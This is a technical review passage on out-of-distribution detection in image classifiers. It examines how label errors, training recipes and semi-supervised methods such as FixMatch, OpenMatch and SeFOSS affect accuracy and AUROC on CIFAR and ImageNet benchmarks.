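The last step is the weak one, because calibration on known classes doesn't measure how a classifier handles outliers. Across the 56 ImageNet networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17. That correlation came almost entirely from networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier).

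Another possible reason is that learning to separate the known classes also separates them from similar unknown ones. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with and without class labels. They then trained a linear classifier to tell CIFAR-100 features from outlier features. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, labels raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890. With images of house numbers as outliers, the AUROC was already above 0.999 without labels.

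When the linear classifier was tested on outliers from sources it had not trained on, labels improved detection much more, by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and about 6 on far-OOD images. The paper's theory also predicts that labels help most with near-OOD inputs. These results support the idea that class knowledge improves the features themselves, although a detector normally has no labelled outliers to train on.

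### What happens when the labels contain errors

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied the opposite case, in which wrong training labels make the classifier less accurate. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, with three random seeds each, and saved two versions from every run. They tested the resulting 396 classifiers with 20 detectors on seven outlier datasets.

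Some of the label errors were real mistakes by the three people who labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A majority vote was wrong for 9% of the images, and choosing the worst of the three labels gave an error rate of 40%. The researchers also made artificial label sets with the same error rates, in which the errors either fell evenly on all images or followed the real pattern of confusion between classes. They always used correct labels for testing.

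The median AUROC fell by more than 5 points when 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The table shows each detector's best AUROC across the CIFAR-10 networks, for correct labels and for labels with real human errors. The GRAM detector compares correlations between features in several layers with the range found in the training images.

| Detector | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
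| Softmax confidence | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Maximum logit | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.835 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 |

Detectors based on distances or other feature statistics generally performed best, but they were also affected. GRAM's performance also depended heavily on the network design. It worked best on a ResNet and was often worse than chance on the other two.

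At the same error rate, different kinds of labelling error led to similar accuracy, but evenly spread errors harmed detection most and human errors least. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that evenly spread errors make a network less confident about everything. Human errors are concentrated on confusing images, so the network can stay confident about the rest.

They then divided the familiar test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. For softmax confidence, the median AUROC for separating misclassified images from outliers was about 0.5, which is chance level. Only four of the 20 detectors, all of which use features, had a median of at least 0.6, and none of the others exceeded 0.55. These figures varied little with the network's accuracy.

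### How accuracy raises AUROC by arithmetic alone

This result suggests a simple way to split the AUROC into two parts. AUROC compares a random familiar image with a random outlier. If the network's accuracy is a, the familiar image is one it classifies correctly with probability a, and one it misclassifies with probability 1 − a. Therefore

AUROC = a · R + (1 − a) · W

where R is the AUROC for correctly classified images against outliers, and W is the AUROC for misclassified images against the same outliers. The formula is exact and applies to any detection score.

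Suppose R is 0.95 and W is 0.50. At 60% accuracy, the overall AUROC is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

and at 95% accuracy it is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.93

The detector is no better at separating either group from outliers. The AUROC rises only because more of the familiar images belong to the group that was already easy to separate.

By the same arithmetic, a rise in accuracy can hide a fall in R. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while R falls from 0.95 to 0.87, the overall AUROC still rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

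The effect of accuracy on the overall AUROC depends on the difference between R and W. Krumpl and colleagues measured R and W for their 56 networks. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much the overall AUROC would rise if accuracy increased by ten percentage points and R and W stayed the same.

| Detector | R, correctly classified | W, misclassified | Rise in AUROC |
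|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

This helps explain why Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the strongest correlation between accuracy and detection for softmax confidence. Galil and colleagues used the same score to calculate their correlations.

The arithmetic is only part of the explanation. In the ImageNet networks, softmax confidence separated misclassified images from outliers better than chance. R and W also rose and fell together across networks, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some networks are therefore better at detection in both groups, which the share of mistakes can't explain. R and W can also change as accuracy improves. The images that a better network newly gets right are often difficult, and adding them to the correctly classified group could lower R.

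A low W also matters less for some uses than for others. If a system passes rejected images to a person, it helps to reject a familiar image that the network would have misclassified. Such rejections are a problem if the system treats every rejected image as something new, for example to collect examples of an unknown species.

### When higher accuracy comes with worse detection

Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks provide a more controlled test because they are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differ only in their training recipe. The researchers tested each with 21 detectors on eight sets of outliers, which ranged from classes similar to the known ones to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

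Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.04.

The rise does not clearly show that accuracy helps. About half of the networks below the baseline were trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy and also compresses the differences between logits. Stronger adversarial training could therefore reduce both accuracy and detection without the lower accuracy causing the worse detection.

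The decline is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the order of the results. But this calculation combines all the detectors, and differences between detectors and between kinds of outlier hide much of the effect of training. The drop is clearer when the results are first averaged over detectors and outliers. The 17 networks with an accuracy above the baseline but below 79% have an average AUROC of about 0.86, and the nine above 79% average about 0.82.

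How a classifier is trained matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than how accurate it becomes. The table shows AUROC averaged over all detectors and outlier sets. The first row is a network from the adversarial series with alterations of size zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 0.889 |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
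| RandAugment | 77.65% | 0.888 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and an average of the network's weights. RandAugment, AugMix and MixUp give almost the same accuracy, but MixUp's AUROC is about 5 points lower than that of the other two.

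Krumpl and colleagues examined the features to find out why. MixUp and CutMix shortened the feature vectors, reduced their spread and made them vary in fewer directions. The same effects were stronger with TorchVision 2, which also made near-zero features more than a hundred times as common. The top logits of familiar images then fell in a narrower range, which overlapped more with the range for outliers. This is probably because blended labels discourage very large differences between logits.

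Detectors that depend on the size of logits or features worsened most. The next table shows FPR95, where lower is better, for photographs of plants and animals from outside the known classes. The ReAct detector caps unusually large features before computing the energy.

| Detector | Original recipe | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
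| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is by far the better of the two with the original recipe but the worse with TorchVision 2. Performance dropped less for detectors that use distances or correlations between features. GRAM's AUROC, for example, was on average only 1.7 points lower with the other recipes than with the original.

An analysis of the variation in AUROC supports the same conclusion. The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation, the particular combination of recipe and detector 21%, the recipe alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. In a small check, four vision transformers, also trained only on ImageNet, were more accurate but no better at detection.

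These results are compatible with the large gains reported by Vaze and colleagues, who started from a much weaker baseline on small datasets, where a network still had a lot to learn about its known classes. Krumpl and colleagues found the decline only when accuracy exceeded that of a well-trained standard network.

### What carries over to pseudo-labels

Wrong pseudo-labels are label errors, and they can be about as common as the human labelling errors that reduced detection on CIFAR-10. The share of pseudo-labels that were wrong was 3.5% in Sohn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 250 labels and more than 13% in Rahman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 example.

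The comparison is loose, however. Pseudo-label errors are probably more like human errors than evenly spread ones, because a network also makes most of its mistakes on confusing images, and this would make them less harmful. But a wrong pseudo-label agrees with the network's own prediction and makes it more confident, whereas a human error often conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images. Random label errors tend to lower confidence on familiar images, so they could damage detection in a different way from pseudo-label errors.

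Strong augmentation seems less likely to harm out-of-distribution detection. RandAugment, one of the two forms of strong augmentation used in FixMatch, hardly changed the average AUROC in the ImageNet tests. MixMatch and CalibrateMix also blend images, which FixMatch doesn't, so they may be at greater risk of the compressed features that accompany MixUp.

All of this is inference, because neither Humblot-Renaux and colleagues nor Krumpl and colleagues tested training on pseudo-labels, but the formula for AUROC gives a rough idea of what to expect. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.5% to 88.6%. If R stayed at 0.95 and W at 0.50, that gain alone would raise the overall AUROC from 0.66 to 0.90. If accuracy rises that much and the AUROC of softmax confidence barely changes, detection has probably become worse for at least one of the two groups of familiar images.

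## How well do semi-supervised classifiers recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Semi-supervised classifiers are often poor at recognising the kinds of outlier that were in their unlabelled pool. In most direct tests, FixMatch was far more accurate than a network trained on the labelled images alone, but worse at detecting these outliers. Its effect on outliers that were not in the pool is less clear, because one study found large improvements and another found a decline. The very little evidence on pools without outliers favours FixMatch.

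### Accuracy and detection in the same networks

Wallin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between FixMatch and a labels-only network in their 2023 study of open-set learning. They mixed known-class images with outliers from one other dataset to make each unlabelled pool, then tested the networks on new images from both sources. Both networks used energy as the detection score, and each result is an average over five draws of labelled images. The table lists the labels-only result first and the FixMatch result second.

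| Known classes and labels | Outliers in the pool | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-100 | 54.5 → 92.7 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | SVHN | 54.0 → 94.8 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100 | 75.6 → 94.1 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | SVHN | 76.7 → 94.9 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | CIFAR-10 | 34.6 → 72.0 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | SVHN | 33.2 → 69.4 | 0.57 → 0.49 |
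| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 59.1 → 77.7 | 0.71 → 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | SVHN | 60.3 → 75.9 | 0.76 → 0.48 |

Accuracy rose by at least 15 points in all eight rows, but AUROC fell in six. When the known classes came from CIFAR-100, FixMatch detected outliers no better than chance. With 2,500 labels, it scored a CIFAR-10 outlier as more familiar than a known-class image 54% of the time.

Increasing the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 1,000 to 4,000 raised the labels-only network's AUROC on house numbers from 0.61 to 0.80, while FixMatch's stayed at 0.67. FixMatch therefore looks slightly better than the labels-only network with 1,000 labels and clearly worse with 4,000.

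Wallin and colleagues also used random noise as outliers. AUROC rose in two of those four settings and fell in the other two, but the labels-only results varied so much between draws (standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.22) that these changes are weak evidence.

The labels-only network is a weak baseline. It trained for 50,000 steps, compared with about a million for FixMatch, and with 4,000 labels it is about ten points less accurate than the labels-only network Sohn and colleagues trained with strong augmentation. A better baseline would probably also detect outliers better, which would make FixMatch look worse. But FixMatch's longer training could change the energy scores even without pseudo-labels, so this comparison alone can't show that pseudo-labels cause the decline.

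### How a wolf becomes a confident dog

CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs but no class for wolves, which appear in CIFAR-100. If a CIFAR-10 network gives a weakly augmented image of a wolf a probability of 0.96 for "dog", that is high enough for FixMatch to train the network to classify the strongly augmented version as a dog.

If the prediction for this strong view is 0.6 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.1 horse, the cross-entropy loss pushes each logit in proportion to the target minus the prediction. The pushes are +0.4 for dog, −0.3 for cat and −0.1 for horse, so both the top logit and the confidence rise. Negative energy, log Σ exp(zᵢ), rises too. For a small step of size η, it changes by about

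η · (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.14η

The wolf therefore looks more familiar on all three logit-based scores, so switching between them does not avoid the problem. This calculation assumes that training adjusts the logits directly, whereas real training changes weights that affect the logits of every image.

When the model already gives the strongly augmented image of a real dog a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the dog's score is only 0.01 in size, so the wolf's score starts to catch up with the dog's.

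The update also affects other images of wolves, because they share features with the first one. A wolf that had a confidence of 0.90 may now pass the threshold, and the network then trains on that photograph as a dog too. Over many steps, the network comes to classify wolves in general as dogs with high confidence. If it had mislabelled a cat, the labelled cats would help correct the error, but no labelled image shows that a wolf is not a dog.

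An experiment by Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, supports this last step. They took a network that could classify the digits 0 to 4 and fine-tuned it on its original labelled images plus a mixed pool of digits that all had the same arbitrary label. The network learned this label for the unknown digits, 5 to 9, well before the known ones. The labelled images contradict the arbitrary label for most known digits but for none of the unknown ones.

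Pseudo-labelling errors can also appear late in training. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) recorded when each pseudo-label first appeared during training on species photographs. Most correct labels appeared early, while labels that placed an unknown species in too specific a group appeared later, in separate peaks. The share of correct labels among the outliers gradually fell.

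### Separating the effect of pseudo-labels

The 2023 study includes three experiments that help identify the cause. In one, Wallin and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-100 images in the pool for FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They raised the share to 50% by adding outliers while keeping all the CIFAR-10 images, then raised it further by removing CIFAR-10 images.

AUROC fell quickly for all three methods as outliers entered the unlabelled pool, but the accuracy of FixMatch and UDA did not drop significantly while the share of outliers was below 40%. MixMatch lost accuracy sooner, probably because it blends outliers with known-class images. Detection can therefore get much worse before accuracy drops significantly. The results are published as curves without exact values, but they compare each method with itself at different shares of outliers, so they show that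 much of the harm comes from outliers in the pool.

Wallin and colleagues also trained a network on the same contaminated pools without pseudo-labels. It learned from the labelled images and from a loss that rewards similar features for two versions of an unlabelled image. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its AUROC after 50,000 steps was 0.86 when the outliers came from CIFAR-100 and 1.00 when they were house numbers. Its AUROC was higher than that of both FixMatch and the labels-only network in all 12 settings, including those with noise. A full training run without pseudo-labels reached 93.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 with the CIFAR-100 outliers, compared with 94.1% and 0.69 for FixMatch. A network can therefore train on a pool containing outliers without damaging detection, and still be nearly as accurate as FixMatch.

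The remaining experiment changed how many images received pseudo-labels. The researchers' method, SeFOSS, gives pseudo-labels only to images whose energy is below a limit, so a higher limit includes more images. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels and CIFAR-10 outliers, AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 at the four lowest limits, then fell to 0.68 and 0.57 at the two highest. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% throughout. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a controlled test of the feedback loop because the rest of the training was the same, but it covers only one pair of datasets.

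### How higher accuracy can hide the decline

Even where FixMatch's AUROC rose, detection may have become worse for the images it classifies correctly. A rough estimate comes from the formula AUROC = a · R + (1 − a) · W, where a is accuracy, R is the AUROC for correctly classified images and W is the AUROC for misclassified ones. Wallin and colleagues did not report R or W, so the calculation below assumes W is 0.50, or chance, for both networks.

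| CIFAR-10 labels, with CIFAR-100 outliers | Overall AUROC | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

With 4,000 labels, the estimated fall in R is more than twice the fall in overall AUROC. With 1,000 labels, R falls but overall AUROC rises because FixMatch misclassifies far fewer images.

These figures are only illustrative. If W were 0.60 instead of 0.50, R would rise slightly with 1,000 labels, from 0.64 to 0.66. The conclusion for 4,000 labels is firmer. As long as the labels-only network separates its correctly classified images from outliers better than it separates its misclassified images from them, higher accuracy alone would have raised its AUROC, so R or W must have fallen.

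### Outliers that were not in the pool

Sun and Wang (2022), in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*, tested the same networks on outliers from the pool and on outliers from other datasets. They used 100 labels per class and scored inputs by softmax confidence. FixMatch and the labels-only network both trained for 131,072 steps, so training length can't explain the differences between them.

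As before, each entry gives the labels-only AUROC followed by that of FixMatch. The unseen result is an average over several datasets.

| Known classes | Outliers in the pool | Seen outliers | Unseen outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 from ImageNet | 0.66 → 0.45 | 0.65 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26,032 from SVHN | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 from CIFAR-100 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.91 |
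| CIFAR-10 animals | 20,000 vehicles | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 from ImageNet | 0.70 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26,032 from SVHN | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 living things | 17,500 non-living | 0.76 → 0.39 | 0.74 → 0.73 |

FixMatch got worse at detecting seen outliers in seven of the eight settings, and better at detecting unseen ones in seven. When the CIFAR-10 pool included house numbers, its AUROC was 0.40 on new house numbers but 0.93 on the other datasets. This pattern suggests that pseudo-labelling damaged detection only for the kinds of image that the network learned to treat as known classes, since general damage should have lowered both figures.

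The number of outliers in the pool may also matter. The only improvement on seen outliers and the smallest decline both came from pools with 10,000 outliers. Wallin and colleagues used the same number of CIFAR-10 labels but had 50,000 CIFAR-100 images in the pool. They measured an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.77, though they also used a different score and trained for longer.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement on unseen outliers. When the known classes were the CIFAR-10 animals, FixMatch raised accuracy from 51.6% to 93.6%. If W is again 0.50 and R had stayed the same, the accuracy gain alone would have raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71, but the measured AUROC was 0.91. The FixMatch classifier may have learned more of the features that define each class, making it less confident about an unfamiliar object that has only one of them. Sun and Wang did not test this explanation.

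However, their results probably exaggerate both effects. Images from all thousand ImageNet classes counted as outliers, although many show dogs, birds, ships and other CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that rightly accepts them gets a lower AUROC. The rows with house numbers and vehicles in the pool are less affected by this problem. The labels-only networks were also only 52% to 58% accurate on CIFAR-10, which left plenty of room for improvement. The unseen average includes many far-OOD images, such as scenes, textures and artificial blobs, so it is a poor measure of near-OOD detection.

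Saito and colleagues got the opposite result for unseen outliers. They also trained on CIFAR-10 animals with vehicles in the unlabelled pool and 100 labels per class, but they added a separate outlier detector to each network and used its output as the score. FixMatch's AUROC was lower than the labels-only network's both on the vehicles (0.604 against 0.647) and on average over four unseen datasets (0.739 against 0.808).

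However, Sun and Wang's FixMatch network was 93.6% accurate, whereas Saito and colleagues' was only 70.2% accurate, less than a point above their labels-only network. Wallin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies got poor results from FixMatch because they departed from its original settings, for example by training for fewer steps. Saito and colleagues' result may therefore show what happens when a network trains on wrong labels for outliers without learning much more about its known classes.

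FixMatch improved outlier detection on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, of which 20 were known and 10 were outliers in the unlabelled pool. With 10% of the labels, it raised accuracy from 79.1% to 87.1% and the AUROC on those outliers from 0.803 to 0.886. On photographs of flowers, which were not in the pool, AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.819.

Saito and colleagues suggest that these outliers were easy enough for the confidence threshold to exclude. They point to the labels-only AUROC of 0.80, which was higher than in their other experiments. But in one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, the labels-only AUROC was almost the same, at 0.799, and FixMatch lowered it to 0.758. The labels-only AUROC alone is therefore not enough to predict whether FixMatch will help.

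These two studies disagree about CIFAR-10 and use different scores, so it's not yet possible to say how FixMatch usually affects unseen outliers.

### Detection with a clean pool

There is less evidence about detection when the unlabelled pool is clean than when it contains outliers. Sun and Wang used 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and varied the number of ImageNet outliers in the pool from zero to 50,000. They report that their own detection method beat the others at every level except zero, where FixMatch was slightly better. This implies that FixMatch also detected outliers better than the labels-only network when its pool was clean.

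In Wallin and colleagues' experiment with 4,000 labels, detection was also better with a clean pool than with a contaminated one. Both results fit the idea that pseudo-labelling harms detection mainly by giving known-class labels to outliers, which a clean pool doesn't contain.

However, the evidence is limited. Each study tested only CIFAR-10 with one source of outliers, and reported the clean-pool results only as points on a graph. A network trained on 1,000 labels is also a weak baseline. A stricter test would compare FixMatch with a supervised network of the same accuracy, since the gain in accuracy could be masking any harm that pseudo-labels do to detection.

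Neither study reports detection results for a clean pool with four labels per class, where FixMatch improves accuracy most. The closest result is from a contaminated pool. With 25 labels per class and ImageNet outliers, Sun and Wang found that FixMatch lowered AUROC from 0.53 to 0.42 on seen outliers and raised it from 0.53 to 0.85 on unseen ones.

### Pretrained networks and other images

Pretraining does not prevent the problem when the unlabelled pool contains outliers. Wallin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on fixed DINOv2 features to place images in a tree of categories. An image of a known species should be placed at that species, and an image of an unknown species at the closest group above it, so an unknown warbler belongs under "warblers". The error is the number of steps in the tree between the predicted and correct positions, averaged so that each category counts equally.

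The table compares a labels-only classifier with one that also uses FixMatch-style pseudo-labels, at 50 labels per class. Lower numbers are better.

| Images | Error on known classes | Error on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2019 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
| Birds from iNaturalist 2021 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 1.02 |
| ImageNet with a category tree | 0.69 → 0.67 | 1.65 → 1.70 |

The pseudo-labels improved results on known classes but worsened them on unknown classes in all three datasets. With 10 or 20 labels per class, the error on unknown classes also rose every time. Because the DINOv2 features were fixed, the worse results must have come from the layers trained on top of them.

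When the researchers instead gave every unlabelled image a correct label for its place in the tree, the error on unknown classes in iNaturalist 2019 fell to 0.37, compared with 0.71 for a classifier trained with all the known-class labels but no unlabelled images. The outliers therefore helped when they were labelled correctly. Those labels aren't available in practice, so this result is a best case.

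This is a different task from accepting or rejecting an image, so the errors can't be converted into AUROC. The same unknown classes also appeared in both the pool and the test. The study used dropout instead of strong image augmentation, so it tests FixMatch's pseudo-labels but not the full method.

*LoFT* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained model and, because such models detect outliers well, uses the model's confidence to filter the unlabelled pool during training. This could interrupt the feedback loop for outliers the model already recognises, but not for those that already look like known classes.

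PAWS, which labels an image by its similarity to labelled images, also gives outliers confident labels. Mo, Su and colleagues (2023) found in *RoPAWS* that PAWS was equally confident about images from known and unknown classes. Its softmax depends only on differences in similarity. Suppose a familiar image has similarities of 0.9 to a labelled dog and 0.7 to a labelled cat, while an outlier has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, both get a probability of 0.88 for "dog", although the outlier is much less similar to either animal.

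Unlabelled outliers can improve detection if the training uses them differently. Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a network, each with a different arbitrary label for the entire mixed pool. They stopped training before the copies learned those labels for the known-class images, so the copies disagreed mainly about the outliers. When half of the CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other half were outliers, using this disagreement to detect outliers gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble that did not use the pool. They also report better detection of unfamiliar diseases in medical images. But their networks started with large labelled sets, so these results don't show that the approach would work with only a few labels per class.

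## Which training methods aim at both accuracy and detection, and do they work?

Several methods combine high accuracy with good outlier detection, even when the unlabelled pool contains outliers. With CIFAR-10 animals as the known classes, the best ones exceed 90% accuracy and reach an AUROC of 0.99 on seen outliers. FixMatch is often worse than chance at detecting the same outliers. Results are weaker with CIFAR-100, and some methods fail when labels are very scarce. The methods differ mainly in how they treat unlabelled images that look like outliers.

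### Leaving suspected outliers out: OpenMatch

OpenMatch, by Saito and colleagues, adds an outlier detector to a FixMatch classifier, and both use the same features. The detector has a small one-vs-all classifier for each known class. The one for dogs, for example, outputs the probability that an image shows a dog. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to sum to 1 across classes, so they can all be low for an image from an unknown class, such as a truck.

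A labelled image of class y contributes the loss

L = −log q_y − log(1 − q_j)

where j is the wrong class with the highest probability. If a labelled dog gets 0.8 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.1 for horse, the loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.73. The horse output plays no part because the cat output is the worse mistake.

For each unlabelled image, the code takes the most probable class from the ordinary classifier. It rejects the image as an outlier if the one-vs-all output for that class is below 0.5.

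A few labelled images are not enough to train this detector well, so OpenMatch adds a soft consistency loss. It makes two weakly augmented versions of each unlabelled image and compares the outputs q and q′:

L = average of 2 Σₖ (qₖ − q′ₖ)²

The factor of 2 appears because the code compares both q and 1 − q. If a truck gets 0.7 for horse in one version and 0.3 in the other, that class adds 0.32 to the loss. The loss pulls the two outputs together without specifying whether the truck is a horse, whereas a pseudo-label would train the network towards one answer. Saito and colleagues argue that avoiding a fixed answer matters for outliers because outliers have no labelled neighbours from which a correct label could spread.

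A small entropy term also pushes the detector towards definite outputs. After ten epochs, the code starts applying the FixMatch loss, but only to images the detector accepts, and it reselects these images every epoch.

The table gives accuracy in percent and AUROC on seen outliers. The CIFAR rows use 100 labels per class, and ImageNet-30 uses 10% of its labels.

| Known classes | Labels only | FixMatch | OpenMatch |
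|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 animals | 69.5 / 0.647 | 70.2 / 0.604 | 92.9 / 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 classes | 72.7 / 0.799 | 72.7 / 0.758 | 75.9 / 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 classes | 65.3 / 0.739 | 65.9 / 0.661 | 70.5 / 0.868 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 classes | 79.1 / 0.803 | 87.1 / 0.886 | 89.6 / 0.964 |

The gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is misleading, because FixMatch has exceeded 91% on the same six classes in other tests with fewer labels. Those more accurate FixMatch networks were even worse at detecting the vehicles, so the gap in AUROC is real.

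Saito and colleagues also measured how much each part contributes to the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Training | 50 labels per class | 400 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss, no pseudo-labels | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Soft consistency on the classifier | 0.706 | 0.885 |
| Soft consistency on the detector | 0.813 | 0.968 |
| Full OpenMatch, with pseudo-labels | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Surprisingly, pseudo-labels improved detection in the last step, after the detector had removed most of the outliers. Their effect therefore depends on which images receive them.

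### Where OpenMatch fails

This arrangement depends on a detector trained on very few labels. Fan and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 54.9% for OpenMatch with 25 labels per class on the CIFAR-10 animals, although it did well with 50. When they used the same kind of filter in their own network, it accepted only 0.3% of the unlabelled images and left the classifier almost nothing to learn from, which probably explains OpenMatch's low accuracy.

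With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, OpenMatch often collapsed during training. In one setting, Wallin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 18.7%, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on the labels alone. Many of these runs had been much more accurate earlier in training. Saving the network regularly and keeping the version that did best on a labelled validation set largely prevented the collapse, and average accuracy then ranged from 59% to 76%.

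But that validation set had 5,000 images (50 per class), twice as many as the 2,500 training labels in the smaller experiment. It also didn't help detect random noise. With 10,000 training labels, OpenMatch's AUROC on noise was 0.24, meaning that it usually scored noise as more familiar than a photograph from a known class.

### Learning from every image without class labels: SeFOSS

SeFOSS, a method by Wallin and colleagues, uses every unlabelled image to teach the network that distorting a picture doesn't change what it shows, but assigns class labels to only some of those images. A photograph of a wolf, for example, can help a CIFAR-10 network learn this even though it can't teach the network what a dog looks like. SeFOSS adds three losses to the usual one on labelled images.

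- **Self-supervision, for all images.** The loss is −cos(h(v), z), where z and v are the features of the weak and strong views and h is a linear map that the network learns. If h(v) = (3, 4) and z = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the loss is −0.96. The lowest possible value is −1.
- **Pseudo-labels, for images with energy below τ_in.** This is the FixMatch loss with an energy limit instead of a confidence threshold.
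- **Energy loss, for images with energy E above τ_out.** The loss is max(0, m − E)², which pushes the energy of suspected outliers up to m.

Energy has no fixed scale, so the code derives the limits from the labelled images. It first trains for 50,000 steps with only the labelled loss and self-supervision. It then finds the median M of the labelled images' energies and their interquartile range R, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For CIFAR-10 the limits are

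τ_in = M − 0.2R, τ_out = M + 1.3R, m = M + 1.9R

If M is −10 and R is 2, the limits are −10.4, −7.4 and −6.2. An image with energy −12 gets a pseudo-label, one at −9 gets only self-supervision, and one at −7 adds an energy loss of 0.64. Because τ_in is below the median, fewer than half of the labelled images would pass it when the code sets the limits. This is a much stricter test than FixMatch applies by the end of its training.

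The next table compares OpenMatch and SeFOSS, again by accuracy and AUROC. In the CIFAR-100 rows, both methods had 5,000 extra labels, which OpenMatch used for validation and SeFOSS used for training.

| Known classes and labels | Outliers in the pool | OpenMatch | SeFOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-100 | 92.2 / 0.93 | 91.5 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | Noise | 94.1 / 0.68 | 92.8 / 1.00 |
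| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 / 0.96 | 93.7 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 + 5,000 | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 / 0.86 | 76.2 / 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 + 5,000 | SVHN | 63.4 / 1.00 | 71.8 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 + 5,000 | Noise | 59.0 / 0.42 | 73.3 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 + 5,000 | CIFAR-10 | 75.9 / 0.92 | 79.4 / 0.83 |
| ImageNet-30, 2,600 | 10 other classes | 89.6 / 0.96 | 92.5 / 0.97 |

OpenMatch was better at detecting near-OOD images in the CIFAR experiments, while SeFOSS was more dependable. Much of SeFOSS's accuracy advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from training on the extra labels, which it could use only because it didn't need a validation set to avoid collapse.

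SeFOSS has a tuning advantage in some of these rows. Wallin and colleagues write in their supplement that they first estimated the energy limits by looking at test images, then refined them on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, so the results for that pair may be too favourable. The ImageNet-30 result is a fairer test because they reused the CIFAR-10 settings and changed only the length of training.

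### How much do the pseudo-labels add?

Wallin and colleagues removed the losses in turn, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a pool that contained CIFAR-100 images.

| Losses on unlabelled images | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervision | 93.87 | 0.90 |
| Self-supervision and pseudo-labels | 93.74 | 0.90 |
| Self-supervision and energy loss | 93.85 | 0.91 |
| All three | 93.73 | 0.92 |

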